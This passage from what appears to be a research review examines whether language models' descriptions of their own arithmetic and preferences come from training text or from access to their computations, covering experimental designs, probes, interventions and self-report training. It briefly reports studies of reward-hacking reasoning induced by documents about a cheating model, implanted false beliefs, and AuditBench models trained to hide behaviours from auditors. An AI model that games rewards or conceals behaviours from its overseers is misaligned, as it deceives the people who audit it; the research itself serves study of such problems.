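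Another result from the same study shows why before-and-after comparisons can mislead. In a model called XL, the share of replies with written reasoning about maximising reward rose from 0.5 percent to 7.3 percent after training on documents about a cheating Claude, and to 2.2 percent after training on documents about an honest one. Some of the honest documents discussed reward, arguing that following the user's wishes is the best way to earn it. Training on text about a subject can make a model bring it up, whatever the text says about it. A model trained on lessons about estimating might mention estimates more often just because it has read a lot about them. Comparing models trained on two sets of documents that discuss both methods equally often, but differ on which one the model uses, would largely cancel this effect.

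Hu and colleagues measured behaviour, not what the models said about themselves. An experiment with Qwen3-32B comes closer to measuring the latter, because it separated what a model had learned about itself from how it used that knowledge. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, the researchers trained the model on about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain belief although the belief is false. One such belief was a harmless mistake about the biochemical role of lipoic acid. They asked eight questions about what Qwen3 believes and eight about the chemistry itself, and repeated each question four times. System prompts told the model that it was Qwen3, that it was Claude, or that it should play Qwen3.

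The trained model accepted under every prompt that Qwen3 held the mistaken belief. It made the mistake itself more often when the prompt called it Qwen3 than when it was called Claude, and most often when told to play Qwen3. It adopted the mistake much less often when the mistake could have hurt the user, as with the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only above 200°C. When the researchers put the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them, it accepted the claim about Qwen3 but did not make the mistake.

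However, the model didn't adopt one harmless mistake, about haemoglobin, even when answering as Qwen3. It repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space about equally often as Claude and as Qwen3. The researchers admit that the model may have taken "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act like the Qwen3 in the documents. They regard the experiment as a negative result overall, because the model had often learned what Qwen3 was supposed to believe but didn't act on it.

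The same result is more encouraging for self-reports of procedures. To answer "How did you add those numbers?" from documents about Qwen3's arithmetic, a model only needs to know the documents' claims and that it is Qwen3. It doesn't have to change how it adds. If the results carry over to arithmetic, training on the documents should change the model's explanation more readily than its method of addition.

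Another test in the same study examined whether the model's answers depended more on text about itself or on what it knew. The researchers taught it many facts from 2025 and also, correctly, that Qwen3's training data ended in October 2024. If it relied on the text about itself, it should have declined to answer questions about 2025. It declined in 5 percent of cases when the prompt called it Qwen3, 2 percent when the prompt called it Claude, and 17 percent when the prompt told it to play Qwen3. Before it learned the facts, it had declined in 36 to 56 percent of cases. What the model knew affected its answers far more than the text about what it should know. Reports of procedures may not follow the same pattern, because a model can state a fact it has learned without first examining its own knowledge, but adding two numbers does not in itself produce a description of how to add.

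### Choosing the documents

The experiment tests different sources of self-reports depending on whom the documents describe. Documents about schoolchildren test whether the model is retelling a human procedure, and documents about AI models test whether it is applying a general theory of AI. Documents that name the model test for a narrower theory about that model. The difference between text about AI models in general and text that names the model may be small, since *Strangers to Themselves* found that models describe themselves much as they describe AI assistants in general.

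The training text can also use a made-up name for the model. *AuditBench* (2026) used 40,000 documents for each of several behaviours, built around a story in which researchers discover the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. Unlike with "Claude" or "Qwen3", there is no earlier text about PRISM-4 to interfere. But the model has to be told or taught that it is PRISM-4, and it may then treat the name as a part to play.

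Third-person documents ("Qwen3 first estimates the total") are a better test than first-person text because the model has to turn a fact about Qwen3 into a statement about itself. In a first-person blog post, "I carried the 1" is a statement about the blogger. Šekrst proposes that a model's statement can count as evidence about the model only if its "I" refers to the model, and argues that in models without fine-tuning it does not. If the same sentence is the assistant's reply in a dialogue, it is a statement by the assistant, but it also directly teaches the model how to answer the researcher's question. Training on such dialogues would show that models can memorise an explanation, which is not in doubt.

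Researchers also have to decide how much of the new text to use. Wang and colleagues tried between 10,000 and 80,000 documents and found that more documents produced stronger beliefs in every model they tested. Hu and colleagues used 92 million tokens for one set and 150 million for the other, though most of the change came within about the first 59 million. They list this volume as a limitation because real training text rarely covers one subject so heavily. Training on several amounts to find the smallest that changes the model's report would be more informative. If a few hundred documents are enough, ordinary text about AI could plausibly shape what models say about themselves.

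Timing also matters. Most researchers add the documents to a finished assistant, while schoolbooks reach a model in pretraining, before it learns to be an assistant. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that later training would remove some of the schoolbooks' effect. But early text can also affect what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model spec, the developer's statement of how its model should behave, before fine-tuning them as assistants. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values because their earlier documents described different specs.

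*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* shows why ordinary web text isn't enough as a control in an experiment on arithmetic. The study used a probe to score true and false statements inside Llama 3 8B. Before training, the average score was 0.88 higher for true statements than for false ones. Training on documents claiming that the results of calculations depend on where you are reduced the gap to 0.67. Training on dialogues about booking flights left it at 0.88, but training on ordinary maths problems, with nothing false in them, reduced it to 0.75. Maths text therefore changed the model even without the false claim, so the controls for an experiment on addition should include true text about addition.

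### Crossing the text with the computation

Changing only the text can show whether a model's reports follow the text, but not whether they also partly follow the computation. To measure both influences, a researcher can use a two-by-two design that crosses documents describing method X or method Y with models that compute by X or by Y. Each combination needs its own trained models, and the researcher has to confirm that the documents have not changed the computation. The numbers below are invented and show the share of replies in which the models report using X.

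| | Model computes by X | Model computes by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Text describes X | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Text describes Y | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The effect of the text is the difference within each row. Changing the text from Y to X raises the share from 0.30 to 0.80 among models that compute by X and from 0.20 to 0.70 among models that compute by Y, so the effect is 0.50 in both rows. The effect of the computation is the difference within each column, which is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 with text about X and 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 with text about Y. In this example, the reports depend mostly on the text the models were trained on and slightly on how they compute.

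The example also shows how accuracy can mislead. Suppose every reply names either X or Y. Then 80 percent of the reports are accurate when the training text describes the method the model actually uses, but only 30 percent are when it describes the other method. Someone who tested only models of the first kind would conclude that they are good at introspection.

*The Quine Test* (2026) may contain a real case of this kind. The study gave self-descriptions written by ten models to another model and tested whether it then made the same choices as the author on 110 questions about preferences. Ordinary self-descriptions didn't reliably help, but a model that had acquired its preferences from an explicit written policy wrote one that worked almost as well as the policy itself. The model may have observed its own preferences, or it may have restated the policy that produced them. The study doesn't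 establish why ordinary self-descriptions fail.

Other results in the two-by-two design would call for other explanations. These numbers are invented too.

| Text X, computes X | Text X, computes Y | Text Y, computes X | Text Y, computes Y | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | The report follows the computation, or something that the computation makes visible |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Neither matters; older training text may outweigh the new documents |
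| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | The model reports X only if it uses X and has read a description of it |

In the last row, the text and the computation each have an average effect of 0.30, but these averages hide how the two combine. The model seems to need the text to learn the vocabulary and access to its computation to recognize when that vocabulary applies. This result would be encouraging for self-reports, although a researcher who varied only the text would see the report follow the text. A third set of documents that describes both methods without attributing either to the model would help confirm this interpretation. After training on these documents, models with real access to their computation should choose the right description.

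Detecting small effects takes a lot of data. With 100 independent replies in each cell of the first example, the computation effect of 0.10 would have a standard error of about 0.04. But replies from the same trained model aren't fully independent, because the same random variation in its training affects them all. Training several models for each cell and treating each model as one observation is safer.

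The hardest part is getting models that differ only in how they compute. Researchers can't yet train one model to add by carrying and an otherwise identical one to add by estimating. They could compare models that already add differently, such as Llama 3 and Gemma-7B, but those also differ in their training text and much else. Researchers could see how rewriting the text changes what each model says about its thinking, but they couldn't tell whether differences between the models came from how they add.

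An implanted rule is easier to control. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (February 2026) trained models to combine numbers from a table of Greek letters, and that task could be reused here. One group of models could learn to take the difference between the two numbers, and another to take the remainder when the larger is divided by the smaller. With 9 and 4, the first rule gives 5 and the second gives 1. Half of each group would read documents saying that the model uses the first rule, and the other half would read documents saying that it uses the second. Because the rules give different answers, a model could work out its rule from answers in the prompt, so the researcher would have to ask about the method without showing any.

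Experimenters should also question the models at several points in their training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained a model on the preferences of fictional characters and found that it learned to follow them long before it could report them accurately. At one late checkpoint, its decisions scored 0.92 and its reports scored 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. An experimenter who stopped training as soon as the models mastered the task might measure a computation effect of zero that further training would have changed.

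### Ways to get the wrong answer

A shallow belief can produce a false negative or a false positive. If the documents barely change what the model believes, its report will stay the same even if reports do come from text. If the model has learned only to repeat the documents' phrases, its report may change under one wording of the question but not another. The four belief measures detect the first problem. Asking about the method in several ways, and asking the model to use the description, detects more of the second. For example, a model that says it estimates totals should also predict that it will sometimes be wrong by ten. Whether the model reasons in writing before answering can also matter. In the Qwen3 experiment, mistakes that appeared within 500 training steps when the model answered directly took more than 3,000 steps to appear as often when it reasoned first.

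Models can also pick up the style of the documents without their content. The Qwen3 researchers found that training on one new fact made the model more confident about other facts it had not yet learned, but no more accurate on them. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of confident explanations of arithmetic may start to explain everything more confidently. To detect this, a researcher can ask the model how it does a task that the documents never mention, such as sorting a list. If its answer now describes estimating and correcting, the model has picked up a habit of speech. The two sets of documents should also differ only in the method they describe, so that each lesson plan about X is matched by one about Y with the same length, tone and author.

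Finally, the wording of the test can leak into the training text. A language model that writes 40,000 documents about how an AI adds will almost certainly produce some in which a user asks the AI how it got its answer. If the trained model's report matches such a passage, that shows only that the model has learned a reply. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), which studies how a model's idea of what it is affects its choices, guards against such leaks. Its training data were 1,200 short dialogues for each of five self-conceptions. The researchers removed anything that stated or implied a preference, an intention or an action, and had a separate model, Opus 5, check every dialogue.

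An experiment on procedures can't go that far, because its documents have to describe the procedure. It can still exclude first-person explanations, the test questions and close paraphrases of them, and every sum used in the test. If the documents discuss only two-digit sums and the model then explains a four-digit sum by the new method, it has generalised from what it read. This doesn't show that it examined its own computation, since a person who had read the same documents could also apply the method to a four-digit sum.

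## Checking whether the text also changed the computation

A lesson plan that describes estimating may also teach a model to estimate. If a model trained on such documents starts to add by estimating and says so, its report is true. A researcher who assumed that the model still added as before would instead take that report as evidence that models repeat what they have read.

The two cases can produce identical numbers. Suppose 80 percent of a model's replies describe carrying after it reads about carrying, but only 20 percent do after it reads about estimating. If the model adds the same way throughout, the text alone caused the drop. If it also switched to estimating, the drop could come entirely from the model correctly reporting its new computation. The second case compares opposite corners of the two-by-two table, where both the text and the computation differ.

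Training can also make a true report false. A model that carried digits when adding might learn another method from practice on sums but still say that it carries.

### From reading a procedure to carrying it out

Ruis and colleagues had linked worked solutions to documents that explain a method. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether a model can learn to run a program from its source code. They generated short Python functions with invented names, such as Blaankle, which doubles a number and returns the absolute value. The training data contained the code and 30 worked examples for each of 100 functions, but only the code for another 100. They then gave the models word problems that required those functions, without showing the code.

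Qwen3-14B was trained first on the functions with examples and then on only the code of the others. It then solved 37 percent of the problems about functions it had seen only as code, up from zero before training. Either stage alone gave it little or no ability to solve them. After the same first stage, training on one program's code could help as much as training on 100 worked examples of it. Models did better when they wrote out intermediate steps, but the larger ones could sometimes answer without them.

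Cook and colleagues found that models learned less from English descriptions than from code, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Lesson plans in plain English are therefore less effective than code, but they usually include worked sums, which train the skill directly. Repetition also helps. With a smaller Llama model, a single stage of mixed training came close to the two-stage result once the code appeared often enough, and 40,000 documents about one method repeat it many times.

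A model has to learn what Blaankle does to answer questions about it, but it can already add. If it already gets 95 for 36+59, changing its method won't make it more accurate. Cook and colleagues also measured whether the models' answers were right, not how the models got them. A model that had learned only to double would still correctly answer 14 for Blaankle of 7, and would fail only on negative numbers.

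Multiplication provides better evidence that training on written steps can change a silent computation. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer model to multiply four-digit numbers. The training examples at first included the full working, and the researchers removed more of it at each stage until only the question and the answer remained. The finished model got every product right without writing any steps. The same kind of model trained only on questions and answers got less than 1 percent right, and so did one with 12 layers.

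Bai and colleagues found a mechanism in the successful model that the other model lacked. It forms products of single digits, stores them at earlier positions in the text, and retrieves the ones it needs for each digit of the answer. This resembles the written working but splits the multiplication differently. The working for 12×34 is 48 + 360 = 408, because 12×4 is 48 and 12×30 is 360. The model's method corresponds to forming 2×4, 1×4, 2×3 and 1×3 and combining the products that belong in the same column. If such a model could talk and recited its training text to describe its method, it would correctly report multiplying in parts but misidentify the parts.

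### A new method beside the old one

Fine-tuning can also add a method without replacing the old one. Wang and colleagues, who had located the carrying heads in Gemma-7B, fine-tuned the smaller Gemma 2 2B on sums, without text about procedures. In 30 percent of the training sums, a carry affected the leading digit, often after passing through a run of columns that each added up to 9. Another 30 percent looked similar but had no carry, and the rest were random.

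The model kept its old mechanism for short chains of carries and developed a new one for long chains. In the new mechanism, a "target head" attends directly to the place where the carry starts, such as the 7 in 233331+366671. A "detection head" seems to guide the target head by checking the columns as the model reads the second number. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, when the researchers disabled these heads.

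| Heads disabled | Chain of 1 | Chain of 2 | Chain of 4 | Chain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 91.7 |
| Detection head | 100 | 100 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Target head | 100 | 100 | 51.6 | 54.2 |
| Both | 100 | 99.5 | 44.1 | 48.1 |
| Random heads | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 90.5 |

The sum 36+59 has a carry chain of length 1. Someone who repeated the interventions only on sums like it would conclude that the new heads do nothing. The way the model adds also now depends on the sum, so there is no longer a single true answer to the question of how it adds.

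### Teaching models the way people are taught

Several experiments in 2026 gave small models arithmetic in formats that help people. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a one-layer model that got none of its five-digit multiplications right. Writing the answer from the ones digit upward made no difference by itself. Writing out the partial products raised accuracy to 80.2 percent, and doing both raised it to 99.6 percent. In division, where people start from the left, reversing the answer cut a deeper model's accuracy from 65.1 to 30.1 percent.

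Qiu and colleagues suggest that such models may share cognitive processes with human learners. Their interventions are better evidence on this than their accuracy figures, because a format can improve accuracy just by putting useful numbers where the model can use them. In a model that multiplied by a single digit, disabling one attention head raised the loss on basic column products to 5.6, while disabling either of the other two raised it to at most 0.6. The model had therefore divided the work into parts that resemble steps people learn, though it may not perform them in the same order.

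A model trained on answers written in the order of the school method can still learn the digits in a different order. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained six-layer models to add four numbers below 1,000. The models learned the highest digit of the answer first and the ones digit last, even when they had to write the ones digit first. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the statistics of the data, in which the leading digits of the inputs partly predict the leading digit of the sum. When they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit, the model also failed to learn the lower digits.

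Qiu and colleagues observed the opposite for sums of two numbers, where models learned the ones digit first. Their models had one layer instead of six and fewer numbers to add, so it is hard to say what caused the difference. A trained model also doesn't necessarily compute the digits in the order it learned them.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, came closest to teaching a model from procedure text. They used GASING, an Indonesian school method that works from left to right. For 36+59, a pupil adds 3 and 5 to get 8, then adds 6 and 9 to get 15, changes the 8 to 9 and writes the 5 after it. They trained a model with 86 million weights from scratch on 90,000 worked solutions in Indonesian, covering all four operations. It solved more than 80 percent of new problems.

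To test whether the model followed the GASING method, Lumbantobing and Situngkir blocked its attention to earlier steps while it wrote a later one. Blocking a step that the method requires did more damage than blocking an irrelevant one. This was already true early in training, when the model followed the right steps but got many of the small sums wrong. The researchers think it later learned to recall those sums from memory, as people do in mental arithmetic. Their evidence is that the correct digit became easier to read from the last layers just before the model wrote it. But this would also happen if the model had become better at calculating the digit.

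### When the written steps do the work

The GASING model wrote out its steps, so its text was part of its computation. A model that produces 95 in one forward pass has no written steps to use. The statement "I carried the 1" could therefore be true when a model shows its working but false when the same model answers at once.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) investigated when a model works out the intermediate results in a written chain. In a typical problem, the model was given A=1+B and B=2+3 and asked for A. It would write B=5, then A=1+5, then A=6. The researchers trained probes to read the values of A and B at every layer and position. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe was right 50.5 percent of the time for B and 17.9 percent for A before the written chain began. Both figures rose above 97 percent during the chain.

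Kudo and colleagues then replaced some of the model's activations with those from a problem with different numbers. When they replaced activations in the chain of thought, the model often gave the other problem's final answer, especially if the activations came from the latest relevant step. Replacing activations in the original question had little effect. They conclude that the model computed the answer as it wrote and that the chain is faithful to the answer.

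The chain shows that the model used 2+3=5, but not how it added 2 and 3. Kudo and colleagues chose problems that seem to require several steps, and they caution that simpler tasks may work differently. Many models can solve 36+59 in a single pass, so they could write out the carrying without needing it to get the answer.

Some words in a chain of thought may not affect the answer, even when the chain as a whole does. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) studied multiplication and another task with many steps. It found that removing the tokens that held no results did not lower performance, while changing intermediate values could change the final answer. For example, a model may need the 1 in "carry the 1" but not the word "carry".

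Written steps can also be redundant. When Dalton stopped Olmo-3 from attending to the step that applied a carry, the affected digit changed hardly more often than after blocking a random step. The model could still attend to the preceding step, which had produced the carry. Blocking both steps hurt the final version of the model more than blocking a random pair. It also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so not all of the damage came from the lost carry. Still, blocking only one step would have made the written carry seem unused.

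An experiment on procedure text should therefore test the two ways of answering separately. A test of silent addition has to make the model answer without any written reasoning, including reasoning hidden from the user.

### Repeating the interventions

The most direct check is to repeat the interventions that showed how the original model computed its answers, this time on the trained model. For 36+59, researchers could replace the component for 6 plus 9 with the one for 1 plus 2. If this swap produced 93 before training and 83 afterwards, the model would probably have switched from the two paths to carrying.

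An unchanged result is evidence only about the kind of sum tested, as Gemma 2 2B shows. A changed result can also mislead, because the same computation may have moved to other heads or layers. The researcher then has to search the trained model again rather than recheck only the original heads and layers.

Interventions that rarely work are particularly hard to compare. Dalton's better method of flipping a carry worked in 12.5 percent of pairs for the last version of Olmo-3 but in only 1.6 percent for an early one. The later version may rely more on a separate carry, or the method may have suited it better. Probes detected carries about equally well in both versions, so probing alone would not have revealed this difference.

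### Comparing errors and choosing probe items

Comparing a model's addition mistakes before and after training takes less work than examining its internals and doesn't require access to them. Wang and colleagues sort such mistakes into missed carries, extra carries, misaligned columns and wrong column sums. If the model has switched to estimating, more of its answers should be too high or too low by ten.

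Some mistakes reveal how a model computes its answer. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to sort numbers, the models sometimes mixed up digits between two similar numbers, so 6252 and 6217 might become 6257 and 6212. A procedure that compares whole numbers and moves them around could put them in the wrong order, but it wouldn't create new ones.

However, a model that is nearly always right makes too few mistakes to compare. Harder problems produce more mistakes, but the model may use a different method to solve them. Different methods can also lead to the same mistake, and fine-tuning can make a model less accurate without changing its method.

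Probe items are problems on which two methods give different answers even when the model carries them out perfectly, so they can distinguish the methods without relying on mistakes. Correct methods of addition always give the same answer, which is a good reason to use an implanted rule instead. The difference and remainder rules give different answers for 9 and 4, but both give 3 for 7 and 4. The rules agree whenever the larger number is less than twice the smaller, which is true of 16 of the 36 pairs of different digits from 1 to 9. Including those pairs in the test would make a change of rule look smaller than it was.

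For addition, the best substitute is a pair of sums that only a thorough method can tell apart, such as 13337+16663, which is 30000, and 13337+16662, which is 29999. Wang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B hardly distinguished such pairs when it chose the first digit. If a model like this learned to distinguish them after reading about carrying, its computation would have changed.

Probe items show which rule a model follows but not the steps it takes. A model could memorise the remainder for every pair of digits and pass the test without dividing. A model might also treat unusual problems differently from the ordinary ones users ask about.

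If the checks find a change, the experiment may still be useful. Training runs on the same documents vary by chance, so some models may learn the method while others learn only to describe it. Since both groups were trained on the same text, a difference in what they report would suggest that the computation affects the reports. It would not prove this, because the models that learned the method may also have learned the description better.

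## Training a model to describe itself accurately

If models learn to describe themselves from text, developers could give them better text, such as thousands of questions about a model's behaviour paired with correct answers. Several teams have done this since 2024, and the models' reports became more accurate. The training may connect a model's reports to the computation they describe, or it may only supply a better account that the model can give without drawing on that computation.

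### Reporting preferences that nobody wrote down

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, implanted preferences that no text described in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They used 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The options always differed in the same five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light. For each attribute the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character picked the option with the higher score:

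*score* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅

Here each *w* is a weight and each *a* is the option's normalised value on that attribute. In an invented example with two attributes, Macbeth's weights are −40 for ceiling height and 80 for light. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores −36 + 40 = 4, and one with values of 0.2 and 0.3 scores −8 + 24 = 16. Macbeth chooses the second condo, although it has a lower ceiling and less light.

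The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,000 choices, 50 by each character, without showing it the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was using from new choices it made. These estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the fine-tuning had largely worked.

In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily the models were weighing each attribute, but not which option they preferred. The models therefore could not infer their weights from choices they had made earlier in the conversation. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

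| Who made the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, without the implanted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model after learning the preferences from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that common sense helps little when the weights are random. For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. GPT-4o's reports went from capturing about 29 percent of the variation in the weights to about 55 percent (the squares of the correlations, 0.54 and 0.74). The best correlation researchers have found for people reporting such weights is about 0.80.

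The training also made models' reports about preferences they already had more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues tested this on 100 new characters making choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The correlation between reported and actual preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This result matters most in practice, because users ask about what models learned in ordinary training. It is also weaker evidence of access, because models can again rely on common sense. Practice at giving weights on 100 examples might make a model better at guessing what Jean Valjean would want. The researchers compared each model only with itself before the training, so we don't know whether another model with the same practice would have done as well.

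Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect. They note that learning to make the choices may also have disposed the models to give matching reports without introspection. The single added vector that makes a model both take risks and call itself risky would be an example of this. To settle the question, researchers have to look inside a model with implanted preferences, as *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* does.

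Neither a perfectly accurate report of the weights nor a correct definition of a learned function would show how the model computes its choices.

### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, compared models with other models that had the same training, and it defines introspection by that comparison. A model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. A model that correctly reports that it would give 6 as the second digit of 9 × 4 is not introspecting under this definition, because many other models would give the same digit.

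The researchers asked models to predict features of the answers they would give. They might show a model the start of a sentence from Wikipedia and ask for the second character of its continuation, or show it a number sequence and ask whether the next number it would add was even. The model had to answer without first reasoning in writing. Before training, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

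Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. In another experiment, they changed a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, with no questions about itself in the training data. Its predictions shifted towards its new behaviour, which would not have happened if it had relied on a memorised description of the old behaviour.

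"Looking Inward" suggests that a model might predict properties of its own answers by self-simulation, working out an answer internally and then extracting the property. This would give the model access to its answer but not to the method that produced it. A model that simulates itself on 36+59 could compute 95 by using one path to estimate the sum and another to find the last digit, correctly predict an odd number, and still claim to have carried the 1. Models also struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

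### Narrow gains and a moving target

*Strangers to Themselves* repeats this training on four open models and also tests whether it helps them predict how often they do things such as giving in to users.

| Model | Predicting a property of its next answer (% correct) | Predicting its own rates of behaviour (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8 → 73.6 | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2 → 70.2 | 0.13 → 0.20 |
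| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9 → 64.7 | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2 → 71.4 | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The first ability improved a great deal, but the second hardly improved. This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' main result, but it limits what follows from it, because a model can learn to predict its next answer without learning what it generally does.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. They showed a model a few example questions and asked, "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" The correct answer was the number measured from that model's own answers. They scored the predictions on how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when that means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no", a tendency that differs widely between models. For Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation between predicted and actual tendency rose from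 0.46 to 0.93 on 40 kinds of question left out of the training.

But the fine-tuning had also changed the models' behaviour, so the record they had learned from was out of date. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before the training and 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards. The researchers say that Llama-3.3-70B, whose behaviour changed most, also partly describes its old behaviour. By their own figures, though, its predictions fit its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old (0.74). Measuring accuracy against the old record can therefore mislead, but models don't always describe their old behaviour better than their new.

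Changes in behaviour can also make reports look better than they are. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma-4-31B's self-reports improved by 0.41. Predictions based only on how other models behave also improved, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more like the others. The remaining 0.29 may reflect knowledge of Gemma in particular. For Llama, the same subtraction leaves only 0.09 of a 0.22 improvement. No version of the training brought consistent gains across the tests.

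The researchers hypothesise that training a model to report its rate of a behaviour can only add a memorised link between a kind of question and a number, because no single forward pass contains the rate. Such a link is a script, even if it is accurate. Training a model to report a property of its next answer, they think, only has to connect the report to activations that already exist. They suggest testing this by training a probe to look for a model's rates in its activations while it answers.

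### Training on the model's internals

If this is right, training is most likely to work for facts that a model's activations contain. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried such training in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using features from inside Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted a feature's vector into the prompt as if it were a word and trained several models to say what kind of text activates the feature. They took the correct answers from existing descriptions of the features.

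The table gives two scores out of 100. For features left out of training, another model scored how closely each description matched the existing one. For whole activations, which mix many features, the score measures how well the description predicts where the same pattern appears in other text.

| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
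| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a pre-trained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No model; copies the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. But Llama-3-8B described its successor as well as the successor described itself, so the advantage isn't limited to self-description. The larger Llama got much better at describing the smaller model after the researchers pre-trained a layer to convert the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format. Both results fit the explanation in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model's advantage is mainly that it doesn't need to translate its own activations.

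Format can't explain another of their results, because the models in that experiment saw only text. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B" and trained models to predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint. After training, Qwen3-8B got 83.4 percent of the predictions about itself entirely right, while Llama-3.1-8B got 58.1 percent of the predictions about Qwen3-8B entirely right. Without training, Qwen3-8B got 8.9 percent, because it almost always predicted that the hint made no difference.

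Self-simulation could explain this gap, since Qwen3-8B can work out what it would answer without the hint and Llama can't do that for it. However, when researchers later trained the same Qwen model and a version of the same Llama to predict which edits to real users' prompts would change a model's behaviour, each model predicted the other about as well as it predicted itself. Perhaps those behaviours, which often appear only in the course of a long reply, are too hard to simulate in a single pass.

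Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of interventions. A model received activations from "Rome is the capital of" and had to predict whether inserting them while Qwen3-8B processed "Paris is the capital of" would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. Qwen3-8B's predictions were entirely correct 64.0 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B's were 54.1 percent of the time.

Of all this work, the feature descriptions come closest to what a user wants to know about 36+59. A model trained this way might correctly describe its own component for "6 plus 9", but someone would first have to find that component and insert it into the prompt. A user who asks "how did you get 95?" supplies only words, and the training doesn't teach the model to find the relevant activations itself.

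### Reporting hidden behaviours and influences

Three methods train models to report things that developers and users want to know. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single LoRA adapter that makes many different fine-tuned copies of a model describe what they have learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) trains a separate adapter for each model. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to say whether its answer depended on something in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion.

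| Method | What the training uses | Main result | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapters (Shenoy and colleagues) | Correct descriptions of behaviours implanted in several hundred copies | 59% success at finding hidden behaviours, against 53% for the next-best tool | Reaches some models trained in very different ways, with many false reports |
| Task-specific self-reports (Kutsyk and Zieliński) | General questions about the model, and its activations on its own fine-tuning data | Correct reports for 66% of questions, against 39% with an introspection adapter | Each model needs its own adapter |
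| Counterfactual self-attribution (Zhou and colleagues) | The model's own answers, labelled by running it again without the information | Balanced accuracy up from 0.49 to 0.86 | Reaches some new kinds of information but not others |

The scores come from different tasks, so they don't rank the methods, except that Kutsyk and Zieliński tested theirs directly against an introspection adapter.

Shenoy and colleagues implanted behaviours in models, such as mentioning tidal pools whatever the subject or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They tested the adapter on the 56 models of AuditBench, which had been trained not to admit their behaviours. An AI agent used the adapter to investigate each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

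The same adapter produces different correct reports when attached to different models, so the differences must come from the models. In a smaller model, adding a single fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and one vector can hardly contain descriptions of dozens of behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out information already in the model, which seems right.

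Some AuditBench models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it, so when an adapter makes such a model report the behaviour, the model may be repeating those descriptions. Models that learned the behaviour only from examples provide better evidence. For two such behaviours, which the models had never reported when questioned, about a quarter of the replies were correct descriptions once the adapter was attached.

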